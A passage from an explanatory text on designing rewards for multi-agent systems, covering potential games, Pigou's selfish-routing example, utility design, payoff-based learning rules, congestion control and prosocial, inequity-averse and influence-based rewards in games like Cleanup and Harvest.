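U_i(b_i, a_−i) − U_i(a_i, a_−i) = φ(b_i, a_−i) − φ(a_i, a_−i)

for every agent, every pair of its actions a_i and b_i, and everything the others might do. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley worked out the general theory in 1996.

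Suppose the agents take turns, and each changes its action only if it gains. Every change then raises φ, so the agents can never return to an earlier joint action. If there are finitely many joint actions, the changes must eventually stop. They stop only when no agent can gain by changing its own action, so the final joint action is a Nash equilibrium.

The argument requires the agents to move one at a time, or at least rarely at the same moment. Choosing the next agent at random is enough. The agents don't need to know φ, or even that it exists.

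Many natural payoffs produce a potential game without any special effort. Let a site r be worth v_r, and let each of the k agents there receive v_r·f(k), where f can be any rule. The potential is then the sum over all sites of

v_r·[f(1) + f(2) + … + f(k)]

When an agent leaves a site, that site's sum loses its last term, which equals the agent's payoff there. The sum at its new site gains a term equal to its new payoff.

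The two rovers that split the value of each site equally were therefore also playing a potential game. The potential is 10 + 5 = 15 when both are at the site worth 10, and 10 + 4 = 14 when there is one at each site. Selfish moves raise the potential, so both rovers end up at the site worth 10, and the group earns 10 instead of the 14 it would earn with one rover at each site.

A designer wants φ to equal the group's result, as it does under the difference reward. In 2009, Marden, Arslan and Shamma described how to set up cooperative control problems this way. *Communication-Free Distributed Coverage for Networked Systems* (2015) applies the idea to agents that must cover a network without exchanging messages. It uses log-linear learning, in which an agent usually picks the action with the highest payoff but sometimes picks a worse one. In the long run, the share of time the agents spend in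 each joint action is proportional to e^(φ/τ), where τ sets how often they pick worse actions.

This can stop agents from getting stuck hunting hare in the stag hunt. Suppose each agent is rewarded with the total payoff, which is 8 when both hunt stag and 6 when both hunt hare. With τ = 0.5, the agents spend about 55 times as long both hunting stag as both hunting hare, because the totals differ by 2 and e^(2/0.5) is about 55. However, each agent has to know what payoff its other actions would have given.

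### Pigou's two roads

In 1920, the economist Arthur Pigou described the best-known example of selfish choices adding up badly. Drivers can take a long road, which always takes one hour, or a short road, which takes x hours when a share x of all drivers use it. The short road never takes more than an hour, so every driver chooses it. Then x = 1, and everyone spends an hour on the road.

If only a share x took the short road, the average time would be

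x·x + (1 − x)·1 = 1 − x + x²

This is lowest at x = 1/2, where it equals 3/4. Half the drivers take half an hour, and the others still take an hour, as before. When agents minimize a quantity such as travel time instead of maximizing a payoff, the price of anarchy is the average at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible average, which here is 1 divided by 3/4, or 4/3.

Larger networks can't do worse, provided that the time on each road is a constant plus a multiple of its traffic. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, proved this for the standard model, in which every driver takes the quickest route given the traffic. A shorter proof came later. Let x be the selfish traffic on a road, y the traffic there under the best plan, and c(x) = ax + b the travel time. Selfish drivers are already on their quickest routes, so if travel times stayed as they are,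 moving drivers to the best plan wouldn't save any time in total:

Σ x·c(x) ≤ Σ y·c(x)

On each road, y·c(x) equals y·c(y) + a·y(x − y). The product y(x − y) is at most x²/4, so the last term is at most a quarter of x·c(x). Adding up the roads gives

selfish total ≤ best total + ¼ · selfish total

and the selfish total is therefore at most 4/3 of the best.

The bound fails when travel times rise more steeply. If the short road takes x¹⁰ hours, everyone still uses it and spends an hour, but the best plan averages about 0.28 hours. The ratio is about 3.5, and it grows without limit as the exponent rises.

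A toll can remove the loss in Pigou's example. One more driver on the short road delays everyone already there, and these delays add up to x. If drivers pay a toll worth x hours, their travel time and toll on the short road total 2x hours. They are indifferent between the roads when 2x = 1, which gives the best split.

The drivers are no better off, though. Those on the short road lose half an hour and pay a toll worth another half hour, while those on the long road still lose an hour. The whole gain is in the toll revenue, worth a quarter of an hour per driver, and drivers benefit only if someone returns it to them. Software agents avoid this problem because the toll can be a number in the program that nobody pays.

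Such a toll can be computed for each road from that road's own traffic, without a map of the network. But somebody has to install the formula and charge the drivers, so *Learning Efficient Nash Equilibria in Distributed Systems* (Pradelski and Young, 2010) describes congestion pricing as not fully decentralised. The designer also has to know how drivers weigh money against time. If they care half as much about the toll as the designer assumed, two-thirds of them take the short road, and the average time is 7/9 of an hour instead of 3/4.

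*Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* deliberately slows some roads instead of using payments. This can bring the worst-case ratio of total travel time under selfish routing to the optimum below 4/3, even counting the added delay.

### Equal shares and marginal contributions

In Pigou's example the designer adds a charge to existing costs, but when the agents are machines, the designer can write the whole payoff. Suppose k agents at a site produce v·w(k) for the group. An equal-share payoff gives each agent v·w(k)/k. A marginal-contribution payoff gives each agent v·[w(k) − w(k − 1)], which is the difference reward when the default action is to do nothing.

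*Multiagent Maximum Coverage Problems* (2017) points out that an agent can compute both using only the site's value and the number of agents there. No central record is needed, although something has to count the agents.

The best-studied case is covering, in which a site yields its full value once at least one agent is there. Marginal contribution did better in the example with two rovers, but equal shares can do better in other cases. Suppose three sites are worth 10, 9 and 1. The first rover can reach the sites worth 10 and 9, and the second can reach those worth 10 and 1. Under marginal contribution, the first rover can settle at the site worth 10 and the second at the site worth 1. The second would get nothing for joining the first, and the first has no reason to give up 10 for 9. Under equal shares, the second rover joins the first because half of 10 is more than 1, even though its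 visit adds no value for the group. The first then leaves for the site worth 9, and the group earns 19 instead of 11.

In *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, Paccagnan and Marden (2018) calculate how much of the best possible result each payoff guarantees at any equilibrium. Finding the payoff with the best guarantee is a linear program, a kind of optimisation that computers solve quickly. The table gives each agent's payoff as a fraction of the site's value. The last row is for very large teams.

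| Agents at the site | Equal share | Marginal contribution | Best guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.18 |
| **Guaranteed share of the best result** | 50% | 50% | 63% |

The 63 percent is 1 − 1/e, which corresponds to a price of anarchy of about 1.58 in the convention used so far. *Tractable mechanisms for computing near-optimal utility functions* (Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden, 2021) extends the result to other problems in which each additional agent adds less than the one before. The guarantee becomes 1 − c/e, where c ranges from 0, when contributions simply add up, to 1, for covering problems. The best existing centralised methods that run in a reasonable time have the same guarantee, so letting the agents choose for themselves does not weaken it.

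These are worst cases, and typical results are better. Paccagnan and Marden generated 100,000 random problems in which ten vehicles choose among 11 targets and each vehicle succeeds with probability 0.8. They searched every problem for its worst equilibrium.

| Payoff | Guaranteed | Worst found in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share | 57% | 74% |
| Marginal contribution | 56% | 72% |
| Best guarantee | 69% | 80% |

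They also simulated 100 wireless stations, each choosing five popular files to store for nearby users. The stations took turns improving their own payoffs, and all of them settled within 11 rounds. The payoff with the best guarantee also did better than equal shares on average, even though it was designed only for the worst case.

The payoffs in the last column of the first table give a better guarantee than marginal contribution, but the best joint choice may not be an equilibrium under them, as it always is under marginal contribution. If the two rovers with sites worth 10 and 4 used these payoffs, a rover would get 4.2 for sharing the better site and 4 for moving to the other. Both would stay, and the group would earn 10 instead of 14. *Multiagent Maximum Coverage Problems* calls this a trade-off between anarchy and stability.

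The best payoffs also depend on what the agents can see. *Optimal Utility Design with Arbitrary Information Networks* (2025) allows for agents that observe only some of the others or none. In covering problems with such agents, marginal contribution becomes the best design. A designer can't tailor the payoffs to the actual network without knowing in advance which agents will lose sight of which others.

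Sometimes the payoffs must add up to exactly what the group produced, as when they are real payments. Marden and Wierman showed how much this restricts the designer. *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria in Cost Sharing Games* (2014) extends their work, finding that the only rules that share out everything and guarantee an equilibrium in every such game are weighted versions of the Shapley value. The Shapley value pays each agent the average of what it adds on arrival, taken over every possible order of arrival. When two rovers share a site worth 10, the first to arrive adds 10 and the second adds nothing, so each gets 5, the equal share. Paying agents their marginal contributions also guarantees an equilibrium, but those payoffs don't add up to the total.

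*Compensation Design* (2026) finds that when agents have private costs of taking part and the designer has a fixed budget, even the Shapley value can fail to guarantee an equilibrium in which every agent picks a definite action.

### Learning from one's own payoff alone

In a wind farm, each turbine slows the wind for the turbines behind it, so the farm may produce more if the front row extracts less. Marden, Young and Pao (2011) point out in *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning* that turbines lack a suitable way to learn one another's settings, and that engineers understand the airflow too poorly to compute each turbine's marginal contribution. Each turbine knows only its own setting and output. The mobile cameras in *Distributed coverage games for mobile visual sensor networks* (2010) similarly don't know in advance how valuable each place is to watch.

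Marden and colleagues designed a learning rule for agents in this position. Payoffs are scaled between 0 and 1. Each agent remembers a benchmark action, a benchmark payoff and a mood, either content or discontent. The designer chooses a small number ε and a number c larger than the number of agents.

1. A content agent repeats its benchmark action, but with probability ε^c it tries another action at random.
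2. If its action and payoff match the benchmarks, it stays content.
3. If either differs, the agent adopts the new action and payoff as its benchmarks. It stays content with probability ε^(1−u), where u is the new payoff, and otherwise becomes discontent.
4. A discontent agent picks any of its actions with equal probability. It becomes content with that action with probability ε^(1−u), and otherwise tries again.

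An agent is more likely to settle when its payoff is high. All n agents settle on the same joint action at once with probability ε^(1−u₁) × ε^(1−u₂) × … = ε^(n−W), where W is the sum of their payoffs. The agents never compute this sum. It appears in the exponent because they decide independently, so their probabilities multiply. Leaving a settled state requires an experiment, which is equally rare in every settled state. As ε approaches zero, the agents therefore spend almost all their time playing the joint action with the highest total payoff.

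Marden and colleagues analyze a prisoner's dilemma in which each agent gets 1/2 if both cooperate and 1/3 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2/3 and the cooperator gets 0. Two discontent agents that happen to cooperate both settle with probability ε, compared with ε^(4/3) if they both defect. With ε = 0.001, these probabilities are one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. The agents end up cooperating even though mutual cooperation isn't a Nash equilibrium. A content agent rarely tests whether defecting would give it a higher payoff, and when it does, the disturbance usually sends both agents back to searching.

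The result requires the game to be interdependent, meaning that any group of agents can always affect the payoff of someone outside it. The stag hunt fails this requirement because an agent hunting hare gets 3 whatever its partner does. In a counterexample from Marden and colleagues, one agent can affect the other's payoff but not vice versa, and the pair can settle on a joint action with a total payoff of 3/4 when another would give 1.

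The rule is also extremely slow. With ten turbines and ε = 0.1, each turbine experiments less than once in ten billion rounds. If a round lasted a minute, the farm would average more than 1,900 years between experiments. A larger ε would speed this up but weaken the bias toward good outcomes.

Pradelski and Young aim instead for the best of the game's Nash equilibria, and their agents experiment much more often, with probability ε. An agent keeps a new action only if it raised its payoff, and is more likely to keep it if the gain was large. If its payoff changes when it hasn't experimented, the agent becomes "hopeful" after a rise or "watchful" after a fall, and waits another round. After two worse payoffs in a row, it becomes discontent and starts to search at random. After two better ones, it becomes content with a higher benchmark.

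If the game is interdependent and has an equilibrium in definite actions, the agents are in one with the highest total payoff most of the time when ε is small. They don't stay there permanently, and Pradelski and Young note that no rule of this kind with finite memory can guarantee that in every game. In their example, one equilibrium gives each agent a payoff of 50 and another gives each 40. With their illustrative settings, two discontent agents settle on these with probabilities ε^0.10 and ε^0.12, so even when ε is one in a million, the better equilibrium is only about 1.3 times as likely. Different settings would widen this gap, but the theorem describes the limit as ε approaches zero, which a real system may never get near. The 2013 overview *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays* describes the rules it covers as "quite close to exhaustive search".

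These agents need no controller, messages or joint training, but they must all follow the same rule and measure their payoffs on comparable scales. Shah and Marden (2026), in *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, study what happens when one agent doesn't follow the rule. In their prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each agent 0.5, mutual defection gives each 0.2, and an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 0.8. If a faulty agent always cooperates, the other learns to defect, and if it acts at random, the other's behavior never settles.

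An agent can also cheat by running the agreed rule on false payoffs. Suppose it enters 0.9 whenever it gets 0.8, and 0.02 whenever it gets 0.5. The rule then values mutual cooperation at 0.52 in total and exploiting the partner at 0.9, so it leads the pair to exploitation, and the cheating agent gets 0.8 instead of 0.5. The partner can't detect this, because it sees only its own payoff. Shah and Marden use this trick to show that if a rule is based only on an agent's own actions and payoffs, and reliably maximises welfare among agents that follow it, then there is some game in which one of them gains by departing from it.

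### Congestion control and random backoff

The internet's rules for sharing capacity work much faster but depend just as much on everyone following them. Van Jacobson later reported that in October 1986, traffic between two sites in Berkeley a few hundred metres apart fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. Computers were resending lost packets, which added to the congestion that had caused the losses.

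In the classic form of the remedy, each sender raises its rate by a fixed amount each round while its packets arrive, and halves its rate when a packet goes missing. Suppose two senders share a link with a capacity of 10 and start at rates of 2 and 6. Their rates rise to 4 and 8, which overloads the link, so they fall to 2 and 4. The rates then rise to 5 and 7 and fall to 2.5 and 3.5. The gap between them halves with each loss, from 4 to 2 to 1, so the senders approach equal shares using only acknowledgements from their own receivers, without exchanging messages with each other.

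Lost packets work rather like Pigou's toll. Frank Kelly, Aman Maulloo and David Tan showed in 1998 that senders following rules of this family can be understood as weighing the value of a higher rate against a penalty for congestion on each link. Together, the senders come close to maximising the sum of those values minus the harm from congestion.

A sender can gain by cutting its rate less after each loss. Both senders add the same amount, g, between losses, and in a steady cycle each cut must remove the amount added since the last one. A sender that halves its rate therefore peaks at 2g, while one that cuts by an eighth peaks at 8g and holds 80 percent of the link just before each loss. If both cut by an eighth, they share the link equally again, but losses come four times as often as when both halve their rates. The basic protocol doesn't prevent senders from cutting less. Some routers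 keep a separate queue for each sender, which protects the other senders but means the link has a controller again.

When two Wi-Fi devices transmit at once on the same channel, they usually spoil both transmissions. In a common version of the standard, a device with something to send waits for the channel to fall silent and then for a random number of short time slots between 0 and 15. If it gets no acknowledgement, it assumes a collision and doubles the range, up to a limit of 1,023. Without the random wait, identical devices following the same rules would keep colliding. Doubling the range adapts the wait to the number of devices without anyone having to count them.

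Two devices that both draw from 0 to 15 collide in one contest out of 16. If one of them always draws from 0 to 3 instead, it wins 54 of the 64 equally likely combinations, the other wins 6, and they collide in 4. If both draw from 0 to 3, neither has an advantage and they collide in a quarter of their contests. If neither waits, they collide every time and nothing gets through. Most owners are never tempted to shorten the wait, because the manufacturer has already built the waiting rule into the device.

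## Making agents value one another's rewards

An agent that learns its own behaviour is harder to constrain than a Wi-Fi device, since it tends to find any advantage its reward allows. If the agents' interests conflict, a designer can change their rewards so that each agent gains when the others do.

The simplest way is to mix them. With prosocial weight w, agent i maximises

r_i′ = (1 − w)·r_i + w·r_j

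where r_i is its own original reward and r_j the other agent's. In a larger group, r_j becomes the average of the others' rewards. At w = 1/2 two agents have the same reward, half of their total, so they are back to a team reward. At w = 1 an agent cares only about the other one.

### How much weight is enough

In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, an agent that cooperates with a cooperator gives up 2 (it gets 3 instead of 5) and raises the other agent's reward by 3. This is worthwhile if 3w ≥ 2(1 − w), so w, the weight on the other agent's reward, must be at least 0.4. An agent that cooperates with a defector gives up only 1 and raises the other's reward by 4, so a weight of 0.2 is enough.

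| Weight w of both agents | Best reply to a cooperator | Best reply to a defector | Equilibrium | Total of original rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Defect | Defect | Both defect | 2 |
| Between 0.2 and 0.4 | Defect | Cooperate | One cooperates, one defects | 5 |
| Above 0.4 | Cooperate | Cooperate | Both cooperate | 6 |

In the middle row, two equally generous agents end up with one exploiting the other, and the rewards don't determine which. Welfare rises from 2 to 5, but one agent gets all of it.

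*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) expresses the threshold as the largest share of the reward an agent can keep for itself while cooperation remains its best choice whatever the others do. This "self-interest level" is 0.6 in the game above. Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't change it.

The self-interest level usually falls as the group grows. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) discusses a public fund, which in its simplest form multiplies every dollar by k and divides the result equally among n agents. Contributing a dollar costs the giver 1 and returns k/n to every agent, including the giver. An agent that keeps a share s of its own reward, and gets the rest from the average reward of the others, gains by contributing only if s < k/n. With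 k = 2, each agent can keep just under 40 percent of its own reward in a group of five, but just under 2 percent in a group of 100.

The stag hunt responds differently. If the partner hunts stag with probability p, the new rewards are

stag: 4p + 3w(1 − p)

hare: 3(1 − w)p + 3(1 − p)

and stag is at least as good when p ≥ ¾(1 − w). A weight of 0.5 therefore lowers the necessary confidence in the partner from 0.75 to 0.375. Two agents that each put the probability at 70 percent, and would both have hunted hare when selfish, now both hunt stag. But the bad equilibrium is still there. An agent that is certain its partner will hunt hare does better by hunting hare too, at any weight below 1.

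### One generous agent in a stag hunt

Most experiments on these ideas date from 2017 to 2021 and used small neural networks in simple games. In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) asked what a designer who controls only one of the two agents can achieve. In their model, each agent starts with a belief about how likely its partner is to hunt stag, picks the better action, and then raises or lowers that belief after seeing what its partner did. They proved that increasing the weight either agent places on its partner's reward enlarges the range of starting beliefs from which both end up hunting stag.

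We can work out the size of the effect for the stag hunt above. Suppose each agent's starting belief is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 percent. If both beliefs are above the agents' thresholds, both agents hunt stag and grow more confident, and if both are below, they hunt hare and grow less confident. If one is above and the other below, the result depends on which agent changes its mind first.

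| Weights | Certain to end at stag | Certain to end at hare | Depends on who adjusts first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 6% | 56% | 38% |
| One 0, one 0.5 | 16% | 28% | 56% |
| Both 0.5 | 39% | 14% | 47% |

Peysakhovich and Lerer then replaced the beliefs with trial-and-error learning. In pairs, giving one agent a weight of 0.5 helped almost as much as giving it to both, though neither guaranteed a good outcome. In groups of five, the effect depended on which agent was prosocial. When four agents each played only with a fifth, central agent, making that agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that everyone hunted stag. A single prosocial agent had little effect when all five played with one another.

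Even a group in which every agent was prosocial failed to cooperate in one game. Five agents work on a project, each choosing an effort from 0 to 5. Effort reduces an agent's own reward, and the lowest effort in the group limits the project's success. If all the others choose 2, an agent that raises its effort from 2 to 3 lowers its own reward and benefits nobody. The others gain only if everyone raises their effort, so caring about them gives the agent no reason to raise its own.

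Agents' experiences while exploring can also discourage cooperation. In one of their games on a 5-by-5 grid, two agents earn 5 points each by stepping onto a stag together, but an agent that does so alone loses points. The stag moves towards whichever agent is closer. That agent usually loses points before its partner arrives and learns to keep away, even if it is prosocial, so making one agent prosocial helped little. It helped more in a plant-picking game, where an agent can take a young plant for 1 point or wait until it is ripe and earn 2 points for both agents. Agents acting at random often picked ripe plants, so an agent could easily learn to wait if its partner did.

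### Guilt and envy

In Cleanup and Harvest, the waste-cleaning and apple-picking games from the first section, selfish partners have no reason to follow a generous agent's lead. Hughes and colleagues tried another kind of social preference there, using a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had proposed in 1999 for people who dislike unequal outcomes:

u_i = r_i − α/(N − 1) · Σ_j max(r_j − r_i, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ_j max(r_i − r_j, 0)

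N is the number of agents, and the sums run over the other agents. The α term penalises an agent for earning less than others, which crudely models envy, and the β term penalises it for earning more, which crudely models guilt.

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that exploits a cooperator gets 5 − 5β instead of 5, so it prefers to cooperate once β exceeds 0.4. But no amount of guilt or envy makes it worth cooperating with a defector, because cooperating leaves the agent 5 behind, while defecting makes their rewards equal. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are then both stable, as in a stag hunt. An agent with a prosocial weight above 0.2 cooperates even with a defector.

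In the apple games, agents earn rewards at different moments, so comparing their rewards step by step would mean little. Hughes and colleagues instead compared running records. At each step, an agent's record shrinks by a fixed proportion and then grows by whatever the agent has just earned. Small penalties can have large effects because the penalty for being ahead recurs until the record fades. Their best value of β was only 0.05, but if the record shrank by 5 percent per step, the penalties for earning one apple more than everyone else would be 0.05 + 0.0475 + 0.0451 and so on, which adds up to 1, the full value of the apple.

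Guilt worked well in Cleanup. In groups of five guilty agents, two consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, since helping apples grow for the others was the quickest way to reduce their guilt penalty. Envy didn't help in Cleanup. In Harvest, guilt brought only a small improvement, but a single envious agent among five was enough to keep the apples growing. It used a beam to fine agents that overpicked, and the group lost a great deal of reward to these fines.

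Both preferences depended on the timing of the penalty. Overpicking brings an immediate reward but does its damage later, so the connection is hard to learn. The inequality penalty arrives at once, and when Hughes and colleagues delayed it, the benefit disappeared.

### Aiming for a distribution

Social value orientation is psychologists' term for how a person prefers to divide resources between themselves and others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) built this preference into agents' rewards in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*. They describe a division of rewards by an angle whose tangent is the others' average reward divided by the agent's own. At 0° the agent has everything, at 45° it earns as much as the others do on average, and at 90° the others have everything. Each agent has a target angle and loses reward in proportion to how far the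 actual angle is from the target.

They trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play Cleanup or a version of Harvest. In some populations every agent had the same target, and in others the targets varied around a mean. Equality in the table is 1 if all agents earn the same and 0 if one earns everything.

| Targets | Harvest: total reward | Harvest: equality | Cleanup: total reward | Cleanup: equality |
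|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The altruists in the third row want other agents to have the apples, which requires some agents to eat them. Most of the population therefore did the prosocial work, while a few specialised in collecting the rewards, against their own preferences. The agents aiming for 45° may have done so badly in Cleanup because the angle measures only how reward is divided, so a group can come close to an equal division while everyone earns almost nothing.

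McKee and colleagues conclude that diversity helps. The median agent's reward was higher in mixed populations than in uniform ones, at 27.8 against 15.8 in Harvest and 14.4 against 4.2 in Cleanup. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because they trained no uniform population at 75°, the mean at which the mixed ones did best. They trained both kinds at 45°, where the mixed populations earned 98 points more in Harvest, but with a standard deviation of 236. In Cleanup, both kinds earned almost nothing at that angle. Much of the benefit may come from a target of around 75° rather than from the mixing.

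The differences in behaviour within a mixed population are clearer. Agents with higher targets more often left the last apple in a patch alone and kept farther from other agents. In Cleanup they cleaned more waste and set off for the river while they could still see apples. Nobody had programmed these habits or given the agents a way to agree on them.

### A reward for influence

To apply any of these formulas, an agent needs to know what the others earn. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this by rewarding an agent for changing what others do. Agent k's extra reward is

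c_k = Σ_j D_KL[ p(a_j | a_k) ‖ p(a_j) ]

The first distribution gives the probabilities of agent j's next actions given what k actually did. The second averages those probabilities over everything k might have done. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two distributions are, and is zero if j ignores k. Suppose j goes left with probability 0.9 if k moves and 0.1 if k stays still, and k does each half the time. The average probability of going left is 0.5, and k's influence is 0.9·ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37.

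In one Cleanup run, the rewarded agent learned to move only when it was pursuing an apple and stood still otherwise. Other agents could tell from its movements whether there were apples beyond their limited view. The reward had led the agent to signal through ordinary movement, in a version of the game with no message channel.

Influence is not always helpful, as Jaques and colleagues acknowledge. An agent can also change another's behaviour by blocking its way. In a small test, one agent could free another from a box or just eat apples. The influence reward led it to open the box in 88 percent of episodes, while a selfish agent never did, but freeing the other agent happened to be the most influential act in this test.

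The table shows the total rewards that Jaques and colleagues report for groups of five agents.

| Added reward | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89 | 485 |
| Guilt or envy (Hughes and colleagues) | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, computed from the other agents' actual policies | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence, computed from a learned model of the others | 392 | 588 |

Each version of the influence reward beat inequity aversion in one game and lost to it in the other. The method in the third row requires centralised training, because a central process needs access to the other agents' policies. In the last row, each agent trains on its own and learns to predict the others from their actions.

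Jaques and colleagues also trained agents on mixed rewards. In the best setting, each agent counted another agent's apple as 0.85 of its own. This raised the total reward in both games, but the rewards were extremely unequal. In every Cleanup run with a total above 20, at least one agent's reward was zero or negative.

### Exploitation by strangers

In nearly all of these experiments, the agents played with their training partners. A prosocial agent that meets a selfish one in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates and gets 0, while the selfish agent gets 5.

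In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues built a set of tests for such encounters. They compare the situation to a carmaker not knowing whether its self-driving cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. Melting Pot contains 21 games and about 85 test scenarios. A group of agents first trains in a game, and the testers then place some of its members among agents they have never met, with no chance to learn further. The strangers are a minority in some scenarios and a majority in others. Other scenarios fill the game with copies of one agent to see what would happen if everyone behaved like it. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) also tests agents with unfamiliar partners.

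The 2021 tests compared three learning algorithms, each trained once on individual rewards and once on the group's average reward. Overall, the versions trained on the group's average, called prosocial, did worse. In an eight-player stag hunt, two of them scored about as well as their selfish counterparts during training but came closer to random behaviour among unfamiliar agents. They had trained only with cooperators and had not learned how to respond to a defector. In Cleanup, however, only prosocial agents did significantly better than agents acting at random.

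The poor result is partly due to Melting Pot's scoring, which counts only the rewards of the agents under test. A policy that gives up 1 unit of reward to bring a stranger 4 lowers the score, even though it raises welfare. When the testers looked at the strangers' rewards separately, these were higher on average when the strangers played with prosocial agents. The exceptions were mainly games that require close teamwork, where the prosocial agents had failed to learn their part.

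A designer can reduce exploitation by making agents inequity-averse, because an inequity-averse agent stops cooperating with a defector, as the worked example showed. A more general remedy is conditional cooperation, which makes an agent's generosity depend on what its partner has done. Training with a wider range of partners can also help. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) found that training agents to respond to partners with many different orientations improved their play with new partners in some situations.

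### Choosing the weight

The thresholds in the small games came from payoff tables, which real tasks don't have. McKee and colleagues had to try different penalty strengths and settled on 0.2 for Harvest and 0.1 for Cleanup. Hughes and colleagues searched for α and β the same way.

If cooperation always raises the total reward, a designer can skip the search for weights and weight every agent's reward equally. But this recreates the team reward and its credit assignment problem. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that prosocial rewards in general have this problem, because they add variation in other agents' rewards to the signal an agent learns from. For a pair of agents, they also advise against putting a weight above one half on the partner's reward. At w = 0.75, an agent would give up 3 units of reward to bring its partner 2, which lowers their total. At one half or less, it makes a sacrifice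 only if the total rises. The best weight is therefore the smallest one that produces cooperation.

Willis and colleagues measure how much agents must value one another's rewards to cooperate. They first train agents selfishly in a game, adding one agent at a time, and then raise the weight on the others' rewards in steps until the group does as well as it would with a team reward. The test is demanding because the agents have to unlearn selfish habits. In a Harvest-like game, the apples survived in all five training runs with two to four selfish agents, but the harvest collapsed with five to seven. This fits the arithmetic of the public fund, since each agent in a larger group bears a smaller share of the damage it does.

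In one of the two games with seven agents, the group's total reward averaged 295 when agents kept 33 percent of their own rewards and 540 when they kept 29 percent. Keeping even less brought no further gain. Equal weighting would have left each agent with 14 percent, so the agents could still value their own rewards about two and a half times as much as any other agent's. Testing a range of weights corrects the earlier habit of choosing between selfishness and full sharing, but it takes a lot of computation. Nine weights, with five runs of 18 million steps each, require 810 million steps for a single game, not counting the initial selfish training. The result also may not carry over to another game or learning algorithm.

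### Seeing what others earn

Some agents need to know the others' rewards only during training. Peysakhovich and Lerer's agents on the grid use their partner's reward to learn, but they choose their moves by looking at the board. The inequity-averse agents also need a running record of everyone's rewards while they play.

Agents that keep learning among unfamiliar agents may have to rely on the rewards those agents report, which can be exaggerated. A partner that reports ten times its real reward will have its interests counted ten times as heavily.

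The influence reward doesn't require agents to report their rewards, which is its main advantage here, but each agent must still observe the others' actions. Jaques and colleagues gave each agent the latest actions of all the others as an input, and a robot in the same position might not have that information.

### Whether an owner would agree

A company that deploys one agent among other companies' agents may care only about what its own agent earns, but in a stag hunt it can still have a reason to make that agent prosocial. In the worked example, giving one agent a weight of 0.5 halved the range of starting beliefs that were certain to end at hare, and its owner gains 1 per round if the pair ends at stag instead. Peysakhovich and Lerer add that this works only if the partner learns quickly enough. Otherwise, the prosocial agent may keep hunting stag alone and earn 0 per round instead of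 3.

In the prisoner's dilemma, an owner earns more with a selfish agent, whatever the other owner chooses. Suppose two owners each choose between a selfish agent and a prosocial one that gives the other agent's reward a weight of 0.5. Two selfish agents earn their owners 1 each, and two prosocial agents earn them 3 each. If only one agent is prosocial, its owner gets 0 and the other owner gets 5. These are the payoffs of the original game, so the owners now face the same dilemma their agents did. Willis and colleagues assume that the agents commit in advance to exchange a fixed share of their rewards, which would solve the problem if both owners could hold each other to it.

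## Letting agents reward one another

An owner who would lose by making their agent generous may still gain by letting it reward other agents for behaviour that benefits it. The agent stays selfish, and the rewards it gives provide the others with a selfish reason to cooperate. The agents, rather than a designer, then change the reward structure.

### Gifts in the apple game

Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave each of ten agents in Harvest two beams. One beam removes a rival from the game for 25 steps, and the other gives out a reward of 1, split equally among the agents it reaches. They tried three rules for where the gifts come from. In the zero-sum version, the giver loses what it gives. In the other two, the giver draws on a budget that it can't use for itself. That budget is 40 per episode in one version and 1 for every two apples the agent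 picks in the other.

Agents with gift budgets did no better than agents that could not give gifts. All of them overharvested between roughly episodes 1,500 and 3,500, and their rewards collapsed before recovering. Agents that could give zero-sum gifts avoided the collapse and reached their best performance nearly 2,000 episodes earlier.

Lupu and Precup attribute this mainly to accidental gifts early in training, rather than to agents rewarding one another for restraint. At that stage, agents choose many actions at random, so they often give. A zero-sum gift lowers the giver's reward by 1 whenever another agent is in range, and an agent can avoid this loss by shooting whoever is in front of it. The agents therefore learned early to aim, and they already knew how to remove competitors when apples became scarce.

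Lupu and Precup also found that, with both beams switched off, agents from the middle of zero-sum training picked more sustainably than the others. This restraint faded with further training, and agents in all three versions eventually almost stopped giving. Each agent did best by accepting gifts and making none, and because the agents couldn't tell one another apart, they couldn't reserve gifts for those that gave back.

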